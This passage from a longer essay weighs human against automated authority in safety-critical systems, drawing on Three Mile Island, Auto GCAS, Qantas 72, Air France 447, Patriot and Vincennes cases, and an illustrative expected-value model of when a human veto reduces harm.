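Nuclear engineers had to decide how far to trust operators with an automatic response that was already under way. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but a reactor still produces heat after shutdown and needs cooling. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained out. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed.

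About two minutes after the pumps stopped, the emergency system automatically began to inject water, which was the correct response. Within a few minutes the operators cut the flow back sharply because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. Their training had warned them against letting this tank fill, because they would then lose control of the pressure. But steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the tank while the reactor was running short of water. The water level fell below the top of the core, and roughly half of the core melted.

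The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. In September 1977, after a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, operators had cut back the emergency cooling for the same reason. That plant was running at low power and the operators found the open valve in about 20 minutes, so the reactor was unharmed. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned colleagues that operators might make the same mistake again, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

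American standards for reactor protection require a protective action to run to completion once it starts, so neither a brief change in a sensor reading nor an operator's sudden doubt can stop it halfway. The operator must then take a deliberate step to return the system to normal. Engineers usually meet this requirement with a latch. When pressure falls below a threshold, for example, the latch holds the start signal on even if the reading recovers a moment later. In a shutdown, the control rods go all the way in. In emergency cooling, the valves finish opening and the pumps reach full operation.

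The rule was older than the accident but did not prevent it, because it covers starting the emergency cooling, not how long the cooling should run. The cooling started as intended, and the operators were then free to turn it down. Designers could not solve this by keeping the pumps on indefinitely, because pumping cold water into a hot reactor at high pressure can damage the vessel. Somebody has to decide when there is enough water, and this decision is harder to specify than the decision to start.

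The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by leaving less of the decision to operators. About a week after the accident, it told plants of the same make to leave automatic injection running until they had met set conditions. In one of the permitted cases, operators could turn the pumps off once injection had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point. A rising water level in the pressuriser was no longer a sufficient reason to turn them off.

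One can also blame the control room's instruments. If the panel had shown the valve's actual position, or the water level in the reactor, the operators would probably have left the pumps alone. But better instruments would have helped with this particular misunderstanding, while leaving the cooling on would have protected the reactor whatever the operators had misunderstood, as long as the reactor needed water.

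### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the student pilot, is designed to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force lost 34 F-16s this way between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to Fabara, of its 412th Test Wing. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Ground-proximity warnings make them less frequent, but *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) notes that these warnings still rely on the pilot to respond. A pilot who has passed out will not respond, and one who can't tell which way is up may respond wrongly.

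On the F-16, the system predicts imminent collisions by combining navigation data, a digital terrain map and a model of what the aircraft can do. If it predicts one, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last instant, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The F-35 version prompts the pilot first, takes control if the pilot does not respond, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path, according to the U.S. Air Force's *March 8, 2011*, an account of the F-35's collision-avoidance technology.

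Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened whenever a crash was possible would make the aircraft useless. Engineers call an unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive intervention a *nuisance*. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* warns that nuisances interrupt pilots' work and damage their trust, and a pilot who distrusts the system may switch it off.

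Automatic systems avoid nuisance interventions mainly by acting late. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that Auto GCAS manoeuvres only after the point at which a human pilot would have done so. It can wait because it does not need the extra distance *vt* that a person needs to react. An alert pilot will already have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interrupts one who knows what he is doing. A warning has to come earlier to leave the pilot time to respond, so automatic control can be less of a nuisance than an alarm. Acting late does leave a smaller margin for error if the map or the prediction is wrong.

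The pilot can still cancel the recovery using an override, Lockheed Martin notes. Hobbs and colleagues list among the system's requirements that the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off, and that it not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Auto GCAS is therefore good evidence for letting a machine act without permission, but it doesn't show that the machine needs final authority over a pilot who objects. A disoriented pilot might cancel a recovery he needs. Counts of saved aircraft can't show how often this happens, because they leave out aircraft that crashed after the pilot cancelled the recovery.

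Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, gives the highest count, crediting it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, but Lockheed Martin's appears beside plans for 2019 and 2020, so the total may now be higher. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* announced that the F-16 system was being expanded and upgraded, but gave no new count. The U.S. Navy also plans to put Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

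A count of saves also depends on a judgement about what the pilot would otherwise have done. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving F-22s. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one, from June 2020, in which a disoriented pilot had rolled almost upside down and was diving. In the 2016 incident, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself, which is a success for a warning rather than for automatic control. The F-22 version also uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets in advance instead of a map of the terrain, so an activation is weaker evidence that the aircraft was about to crash.

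Even so, the F-16 figures are plausible. Fabara reports losses of between two and three a year, so a working system could be expected to make about a dozen saves within several years, even if it was not on every aircraft. The case of the unconscious student is also hard to dismiss.

### Qantas flight 72

A machine with authority over the pilot can do harm if its data are wrong. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending intermittent false values, or spikes. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigators, found that two minutes later the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by commanding the nose down. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

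The computers were designed to cope with a single faulty unit. They compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally used the average of two. If one of those two values suddenly jumped away from the others, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single short spike. If a fault lasted longer, the computers rejected the unit altogether. But if a second spike came just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could treat it as genuine. They then responded as though the aircraft was close to a stall. The captain pulled back on his stick, which at first seemed to have no effect.

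A soft limit might have let the captain stop the dive sooner, but it would probably not have prevented most of the injuries. FlightGlobal reports that the command lasted less than two seconds, yet it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. The ATSB found that at least 60 seated passengers had their belts unfastened. Advocates of machine control say its advantage is that it acts faster than people can, but that speed also makes its mistakes hard for people to correct.

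Defenders of hard limits reply that this was a very rare flaw in one algorithm. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the investigators' finding that it was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm. On this view, the way to fix a bad protection is to improve it, using several independent sensors and a narrow trigger so that the computers act only when the evidence of danger is strong and consistent. Boeing took the same approach on the 737 MAX when it made MCAS compare the aircraft's two sensors instead of relying on one.

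These measures make false activations rarer, but computers that wait for more sensors to agree, or for a reading to last longer, will respond later to a real emergency and may miss some altogether. The measures also protect only against failures that the designers anticipated. The A330 already had three data units and a method for rejecting bad readings. Its designers had considered spikes, but not two spikes with that particular gap between them. The investigators never established what had set off the false data, so although they could say that the redesign would prevent the same type of accident, they could not say that another unexpected pattern would be harmless.

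In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in nearly the same position as it climbed after taking off from Bilbao. The computers compared the three readings and rejected the one that disagreed, which was the only correct one. They later lowered the nose as though the aircraft were approaching a stall, and the pilots could not fully counteract this by pulling back on the stick. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled it off. The crew eventually took back the authority that the design had denied them by turning off some of the air data units, which put the computers into alternate law and removed the stall protection. Nobody was hurt. The extra sensors had not helped because the same cold conditions disabled two of them together.

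### Do hard or soft limits prevent more accidents?

Supporters of each kind of limit can name accidents that the other kind might have made worse. Those who prefer soft limits often cite the Boeing 747SP that dived towards the Pacific in 1985 after losing power in an engine. To pull out, its pilots put an estimated 5.5 g on the aircraft, more than twice what it was designed for, and damaged the tail. Airbus's hard limits would have stopped them at 2.5 g. Airbus replied that an A320 would never have got into the dive, because its computers would have kept it level despite the failed engine. If both claims are true, the hard limit would have made the dive less likely, but harder to survive if something else had caused it.

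Critics of hard limits also cite a hijacking in the 1990s, when a FedEx flight engineer attacked the crew of a DC-10 and they flew extreme manoeuvres to keep him off balance. No designer would have planned for that situation, but the crew might still have won the fight if the aircraft had stayed within its limits.

American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001 after the copilot, reacting to turbulence from another aircraft, pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side until the tail fin broke off. The aircraft was an Airbus A300, an older type without the A320's flight-envelope protection. A hard limit on the rudder could have prevented the crash, and it is hard to see what the pilot would have lost. But designers would have needed to anticipate alternating pedal movements, because a cap on any single movement might not have been enough.

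Accident rates would be better evidence than a handful of chosen cases, but they do not separate the effect of the limits from other differences between aircraft. The Boeing 737 has conventional controls, so it differs from the A320 in its generation of technology as well as its type of limit. Airbus's own statistics show fewer loss-of-control accidents among airliners with modern electronic controls than among older ones, but the modern group includes Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, as well as Airbus's aircraft. The fairest comparison would be between similar aircraft of the same generation, such as the 777 and the A330. These two have had very few fatal accidents, and the type of limit made no obvious difference in most of them.

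Nobody has shown that either kind of limit is safer overall. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two philosophies carry different risks and that neither is necessarily better, a judgement they base on case studies rather than accident rates. They see a greater danger in applying a philosophy inconsistently or failing to explain it to pilots, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

Designers can choose between a hard and a soft limit for each function. The better choice depends on whether the data or the pilot is more likely to be wrong, since a hard limit does most harm when its data are wrong and a soft limit when the pilot is. It also depends on what the pilot might gain by exceeding the limit. Exceeding 2.5 g may damage the aircraft but save it from hitting the ground. Pulling harder past the point of stall reduces lift and gains the pilot almost nothing, so the case for a hard limit is stronger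 there, provided that the computers can detect an approaching stall.

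## The case for training people to work with automation

Pilots have to know what the machine is doing, whether its limits are hard or soft. They can rely on a hard limit only while it is working, and they need to know why the machine is resisting before they can sensibly cross a soft one. Advocates of training think this knowledge would prevent more accidents than changing who has final authority.

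Advocates of training argue that most systems will keep both an operator and a machine, and that many accidents happen because the operator misunderstands what the machine is doing. Designers can build displays that show this more clearly, and instructors can teach operators to read them. On this view, the remedy is to improve how well the operator and machine work together, whichever has the final say.

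Most systems will probably keep both human operators and automation for some time. Hawley (2017), who draws on more than 35 years of experience with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in *Patriot Wars*, observes that automation rarely leaves operators with nothing to do. Operators' misunderstanding of their systems also contributed to accidents that people usually cite in favour of the other two responses. Boeing had not told the Lion Air crews that MCAS existed, and the operators at Three Mile Island believed that an open valve had closed. Both groups had enough authority to prevent the accidents.

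It is harder to show that training would help. An accident is evidence that one crew misunderstood the situation, but not that training would have prevented the misunderstanding.

### Mode confusion

The operator needs to know which mode the machine is in, what target it is set to, what it will do next, what it cannot sense and when it will hand back control. Some advocates describe this skill as reading the machine's intentions, although a machine has only settings and rules. Adaptive cruise control, for example, slows a car to keep its distance from the one in front. A driver using it should know that it is on and set to 70 miles an hour, so the car will speed up when the slow lorry ahead leaves the lane. The driver should also know that the system may not react to a stationary car, and that some versions switch off at low speed.

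Pilots have many more settings to keep track of. In January 1992, an Air Inter A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The most likely explanation is that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, a descent of roughly 800 feet a minute. But the autopilot was in a different mode, where the digits 33 meant 3,300 feet a minute. Airbus later changed the display so that the two settings looked less alike.

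Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied such mistakes among airline pilots, argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that the typical mode error changes as automation becomes more independent. The operator of a simple device does something that would have been right in another mode, while a pilot whose autopilot changes mode by itself is more likely to do nothing, because he has not noticed that the autopilot now has a different target.

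In Sarter and Woods's simulator studies, experienced pilots generally handled routine tasks well, but gaps in their knowledge appeared in unusual situations with little time to think. An ordinary flight would not have revealed these gaps to the pilots or their airlines, so a good record on the job is weak evidence that a pilot understands the autopilot. Sarter and Woods attributed the gaps partly to cockpit automation, which they thought had become more powerful without giving crews enough feedback about what it was doing.

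### What crews practise and what machines must show

This training uses failure drills, manual flying, spoken checks of the automation's mode and practice in working as a crew. In a failure drill, the instructor disables a sensor or computer in the simulator, and the crew must work out what they have lost and what still works. If the pilots know in advance which failure is coming, they practise the procedure but not the diagnosis. Good drills therefore vary the symptoms and come as a surprise.

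Manual flying keeps pilots in practice and teaches them how the aircraft behaves without its automatic protections. This works only if they practise in the conditions they will meet. An airliner near its maximum altitude, for instance, has much less room for error than it does near the ground.

Many airlines have pilots call out changes in the autopilot's mode. One pilot reads the new mode aloud from the display and the other checks it. This makes somebody look at the display and gives the second pilot a chance to ask why the autopilot is in that mode.

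Training in crew coordination, which airlines call *crew resource management*, teaches pilots to divide up the work, say what they are trying to do and challenge each other. If a pilot says he is holding the nose five degrees up, his colleague can check that he is. A warning to "watch the speed" is less useful because it leaves unclear what either pilot should do.

This training depends on what the machine shows the pilot. A pilot cannot call out a mode change that does not appear on the display, and may not be able to apply what he learned about a failed sensor if nothing in the cockpit identifies which sensor failed. Changes the machine makes by itself should be more conspicuous than settings the pilot chose. The machine should also warn him as it approaches the limit of what it can do.

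*Human-machine teaming* is the idea that designers should treat the operator and the automation as a single unit, in which each can follow and influence what the other is doing. The idea doesn't settle who should have the final say when they disagree, but it does require giving the operator more than an on-off switch. Hawley wants "decision leverage points", at which an operator can influence the machine's reasoning partway through. A human copilot will usually say why he is about to let go of the controls, and may notice that his colleague is confused, but automation does these things only if somebody has designed it to.

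### Air France 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the trouble started, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The copilot at the controls had flown the A330 for 807 hours, and the other had flown it for 4,479. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes what followed.

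At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft's speed readings no longer agreed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the computers switched to alternate law, which removed the protection against a stall. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60 and was invalid for 29 seconds. The pilots had a procedure for this, which was to hold a suitable pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and thrust.

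Instead, the flying pilot moved his sidestick rapidly from side to side to level the wings and pulled it back. Within ten seconds of his colleague announcing that they had lost the airspeed readings, the nose had risen to 11 degrees. The aircraft slowed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. An Airbus sidestick does not move when the other pilot moves his, so the colleague could not feel what the flying pilot was doing.

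The stall warning had sounded briefly at the start. It came on again 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and continued for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The flying pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling back, although he needed to push the nose down. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. At one point the other pilot took control, and the flying pilot took it back almost at once without saying so.

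When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still pointing up. The stall warning stopped at about that moment. It depended on readings from the angle-of-attack sensors, which the computers discarded whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots because the sensors need enough airflow to work. Later, when the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, he responded by pulling back, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning. By then it was probably too late to recover. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, and everyone on board died.

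### What the crew may have believed

The recorders captured what the pilots said and did, so any account of what they believed is partly conjecture. The BEA suggests that the pilot at the controls may have held the common belief that the aircraft could not stall. That belief was true in normal law but not in alternate law. His colleague had read out the change of law, but the pilot may not have taken in what it meant.

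He may also have thought that they were flying too fast. He said he had the impression of speed, and he reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The aircraft was shaking, which pilots learned in their theoretical training to associate with excessive speed as well as a stall, but on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

A third possibility is mode confusion. The *flight director* draws crossbars on the pilot's display to show where he should point the aircraft. During the emergency, the crossbars disappeared and came back several times. When they reappeared just before the long stall warning, they were in a mode that aimed for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, so following them meant raising the nose. Nobody called out the new mode, and the pilot may have assumed that the crossbars were still guiding him to his cruising altitude.

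The flying pilot's previous training may have made things worse. The copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, and they had known the warning was coming. A pilot who gets a stall warning just after take-off applies full thrust and holds the nose about 12.5 degrees up, and the flying pilot did something similar at 37,000 feet. In the thin air at cruising altitude, the engines had little thrust to spare, and the wings were normally only about 1.5 degrees from the angle that sets off the warning. Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

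The crew had almost complete authority over the aircraft, so giving them more would not have helped. The accident is weaker evidence against machine control, because a computer that could hold a safe pitch and thrust without airspeed data might have kept the aircraft level until the readings returned. But this aircraft had no such function, and it handed control to a crew who had not practised the task.

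Training advocates also have reason to think that this crew was not unusually bad. Investigators studied earlier incidents in which airliners lost their speed readings while cruising. Those crews had also tended to treat the stall warning as false, and had repeatedly failed to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Most stayed close to their original flight path, so they avoided an accident.

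### Changes to training after the accident

Air France added a simulator session for its Airbus pilots in the summer of 2009. It covered unreliable airspeed after take-off and during cruise, flying at high altitude in alternate law, approaching a stall with the warning sounding, and landing without airspeed readings. In September, Airbus recommended high-altitude practice to all operators of the type.

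The BEA asked the European regulator, EASA, to require pilots to practise stall recovery regularly, including at high altitude. It also wanted pilots to practise flying under every control law the computers might switch to, and instructors to include surprises in the exercises. A different crash, near Buffalo, was the main reason for a 2013 FAA rule that gave US airlines until 2019 to train pilots in full stalls and in flying manually without reliable airspeed readings. European airlines have had to provide similar training since 2016.

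The investigators did not think that training would be enough. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the messages on the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. BEA recommended that EASA consider a dedicated message for the speed disagreement. It also asked for reviews of how the flight director comes back after a failure and of the rule that silenced the stall warning at low speed. Pilots can learn that the warning may stop during a stall, but it is better if they don't have to remember this while falling at 10,000 feet a minute.

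### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and US Navy trained their crews differently to use similar air defence systems. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help to identify them and guide missiles to the ones their operators consider hostile. Both can also fire without a person's approval, though an operator can stop the engagement. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army taught its crews to rely on the machine, while the Navy taught its crews to rely on their own judgement.

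Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nearly everything on the radar would have been a target. Patriot operates lower, among friendly aircraft, and Hawley warned early on that the automatic mode was unsuitable for this. When the Army first deployed Patriot, it instructed crews not to use that mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of the engagement. After the war, the Army had great faith in the system and reduced the training and experience of its crews. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

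During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The system had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy system and fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted to review each shot before it was fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so they could not fire. About a week later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending them to prepare to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit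 a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

This was another case of mode confusion, as the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten it under pressure. The commanders' precaution also meant that readying a launcher would now fire it. It would have been easy to teach the crews this or show it on a screen.

Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements in the war, so these two shootdowns were a large share of the total. He thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Their training consisted largely of rote drills, which made the crews "brittle" in the same way as the software. An operator who knows only the standard cases is a poor check on a machine that fails in unusual ones. According to Kahn and colleagues, some of the incidents occurred in semi-automatic mode, with a person confirming the shot at a misidentified aircraft. Requiring human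 approval did little good when that person had no reason to doubt the screen.

The Army later added similar cases to its training and taught operators to question the system's identifications. But Hawley reports that the Army did not make the training much longer and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of later software, crews still had similar incidents when events departed from the script. Hawley is no longer sure that anybody knows what training would be adequate for this job.

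### The Vincennes

The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do so automatically. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty, but still told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the right response did not come. Sailors who distrust the machine may therefore be more likely to shoot.

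On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. Iran Air flight 655 took off and climbed along its route towards the ship. Radar operators mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and several reported that it was descending. About four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

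The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including altitudes that showed the aircraft climbing. It attributed the mistake mainly to the crew and the stress they were under. Some psychologists believed the sailors had interpreted what they saw as the attack they expected. Under either explanation, a general instruction to trust people more than the machine did not help, because the people were wrong about what the machine was showing them.

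Neither the Army's trust nor the Navy's scepticism prevented a disaster. Advocates of training conclude that crews need to learn when a particular reading is likely to be wrong and how to check it, rather than learning to trust or distrust the machine in general. The comparison does not show that either service was safer, because their situations and machines differed. Patriot crews were trying to stop ballistic missiles, while the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle. Aegis crews could switch on separate automatic functions for particular areas and types of contact, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing.

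### Can training excuse bad design?

Adding a page to the manual is usually cheaper than redesigning a machine. Having a procedure can also persuade people that they have dealt with a problem. Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew before 2009 that ice crystals could block Pitot probes, and they were replacing some of the probes. But they considered the risk under control, partly because crews had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had not noticed how often crews failed to use it. The regulators also had no established method for checking that a training programme was adequate.

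After an accident, people may blame the person who did not follow the procedure. For example, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the Patriot launchers to ready, because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair, given what the Army had taught its crews.

The best reply is that training should test the design. If ordinary crews still misunderstand a display after reasonable practice, the designer should change the display. But the test has to be realistic, and crews must not know what is coming. Boeing's simulator trial of MCAS was unrealistic because it left out the alarms.

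In *Machine Failing*, Ding objects more broadly that investigators of military accidents pay too much attention to what operators did in the last few minutes and too little to decisions that contractors and procurement officials made years earlier. The US military has usually bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which developers settle the requirements first, then design, build and test the system in turn. Operators have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. This can leave them with confusing displays, undiscovered hazards, and known hazards that nobody will pay to fix.

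The *Vincennes* is one of his main examples. The Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with similar equipment. In the 1970s he fought for an indicator that would show changes in altitude, and lost. He recalls that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

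The reports that the airliner was descending have another possible explanation. Aegis may have given the airliner's track a new number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. Ding points out that the system should at least have alerted them to the change. The official report on the shootdown mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

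The Patriot shootdowns fit Ding's argument less well. A government task force found that the system's trouble telling friend from foe had appeared in training exercises, and could not explain why nobody had fixed it. Testing had also shown that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for a radar-homing missile, but the Army neither corrected this fault nor told its crews about it in training. The failure to fix it supports Ding, but telling the crews would have been the quickest remedy. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much with so little time and information. That seems right for the Tornado, whose attackers had about a minute, but less convincing for the F/A-18, where the launch might not have happened if one officer had known the current mode.

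Ding contrasts these cases with the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The US Air Force scheduled flights with software that its own developers had built in short cycles with feedback from users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the software, the developers fixed it within 12 hours. He acknowledges that this was a single mission. His evidence from accidents is also limited, because waterfall development was the normal way to buy military software, so it also produced many systems that did not cause accidents. Ding makes a good argument that procurement contributed to particular accidents, but his cases cannot show how much safer another method would have been.

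His argument is compatible with training, because operators who understand a machine can help to design it. In August 2017, the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its crew lacked training on the touch-screen steering system and became confused about which station was controlling the ship. But the manuals were also poor, and the captain was used to running the system in a backup mode that removed some safeguards, partly because he did not understand its automatic functions. More training would probably have helped, as would asking sailors about the controls before installing them. The Navy surveyed its crews only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens.

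## When a human veto makes a system safer

A designer choosing between a hard and a soft limit has to compare the mistakes a machine would make alone with the mistakes operators would make by overruling it. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a method for a similar choice, whether a person or a machine should detect failures such as an engine fire. The method compares the two options by expected value, the average result over many occasions.

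The designer needs to know how likely a failure is, how often the person and the machine would each miss one, and how often each would raise a false alarm. He also has to put a value on each correct and incorrect decision. If he counts only the costs of mistakes, the expected loss on each occasion is

r · m · C_miss + (1 − r) · n · C_false

where r is the probability of a failure, m is the share of failures that the detector misses, and n is the share of normal occasions on which it raises a false alarm.

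Suppose a missed fire does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. A person misses 20 per cent of fires and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal occasions, while an automatic detector misses 5 per cent and raises false alarms on 3 per cent. If one occasion in 100 involves a real fire, the expected harm per occasion, counting a false alarm as 1, is about 0.21 for the person and 0.08 for the detector. If only one in 1,000 does and the error rates stay the same, the figures are about 0.030 and 0.035. The person is then the better choice, because false alarms account for more of the expected harm when fires are rarer.

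### A calculation for vetoes

Under a veto, the machine chooses the action and the operator can block it. The same reasoning can also apply to this arrangement, but Sheridan and Parasuraman did not propose this extension, which is only an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose the machine's action is wrong with probability q. The operator blocks a wrong action with probability d and a right one with probability f. A wrong action that goes ahead costs C_w, a right action that the operator blocks costs C_v, and blocking a wrong action costs nothing. Without a veto, the expected loss is q·C_w. With one, it is

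q · (1 − d) · C_w + (1 − q) · f · C_v

The veto therefore helps when the harm it prevents, q·d·C_w, exceeds the harm it causes, (1 − q)·f·C_v. For example, an operator might block half of the machine's wrong actions and 2 per cent of its right ones, with C_w and C_v both equal to 1.

| Probability that the machine is wrong (q) | Loss without a veto | Loss with a veto | Share of vetoes that are correct |
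|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.068 | 74% |
| 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0248 | 20% |

The same operator's vetoes cut the loss by about a third when the machine is wrong one time in ten, but more than double it when the machine is wrong one time in a hundred. They break even at a machine error rate of about q = 0.038, below which most vetoes are mistakes.

Making the operator more vigilant may not solve this. At q = 0.01, an operator who blocked every wrong action but still blocked 2 per cent of the right ones would do more harm than good, since the loss would be 0.0198, compared with 0.010 without a veto. Reducing f to 0.005 while leaving d at 0.5 would bring the loss just below 0.010. When a machine is reliable, teaching operators when to leave it alone may therefore matter more than teaching them to catch more of its errors. A course made up entirely of machine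 failures could lead them to block more right actions.

A wrong action and a mistaken veto rarely do equal harm, however. At q = 0.01, the veto still helps if the wrong action does more than about four times as much harm. A machine that can put an airliner into a dive when nothing is wrong easily meets this condition, if the pilots can safely fly without its help for a while. The emergency cooling at Three Mile Island is closer to the opposite case, because the operators' mistaken decision to cut it back led to the meltdown.

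Automatic ground collision avoidance is harder to classify. An unnecessary pull-up usually just interrupts a manoeuvre, whereas cancelling a necessary one may kill the pilot, which seems to favour a system the pilot cannot override. But the value of an override also depends on how often disoriented pilots would cancel a recovery they need, compared with how often false activations would be dangerous.

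The assumption that blocking a wrong action leaves no risk of harm is reasonable for a machine that acts when there is no danger. But if a collision-avoidance system correctly detects another aircraft and picks the wrong direction, a pilot who blocks the manoeuvre is still on a collision course. If the expected harm from the remaining danger is C_b, the veto prevents only q·d·(C_w − C_b) of harm, which may be very little if the operator has no better plan.

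### Time and attention

The calculation also leaves out time. Waiting to see whether the operator objects delays even the machine's right actions, but if the machine acts at once, the operator can only interrupt it, perhaps after it has done the damage. On Qantas flight 72, even a captain with perfect judgement would have had trouble blocking the first nose-down command in time.

An operator's d is therefore the share of wrong actions he blocks in time, and it varies with the circumstances. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied how drivers respond when automated steering fails without warning. Their reaction times and steering corrections depended on the failure's severity and how much else they had to think about. A model based on these results predicted many unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. These results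 apply more directly to drivers than to airline crews at cruising altitude, who may have more time to respond but a more confusing fault to diagnose.

The operator's d may fall as the machine improves, because people check reliable automation less. Suppose that engineers reduce q from 0.10 to 0.05. The veto would still help if d stayed at 0.5, but it would do harm if the operator stopped looking closely and d fell below 0.38. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. Reviewing résumés differs from handling an emergency in flight, but the result shows why a designer can't assume that d measured on an old system will stay the same on a better one.

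### Do people improve on the machine's decisions?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared the performance of people, AI systems and the two together on the same task. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. These people could replace the AI's answer with their own as well as veto it.

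The researchers measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

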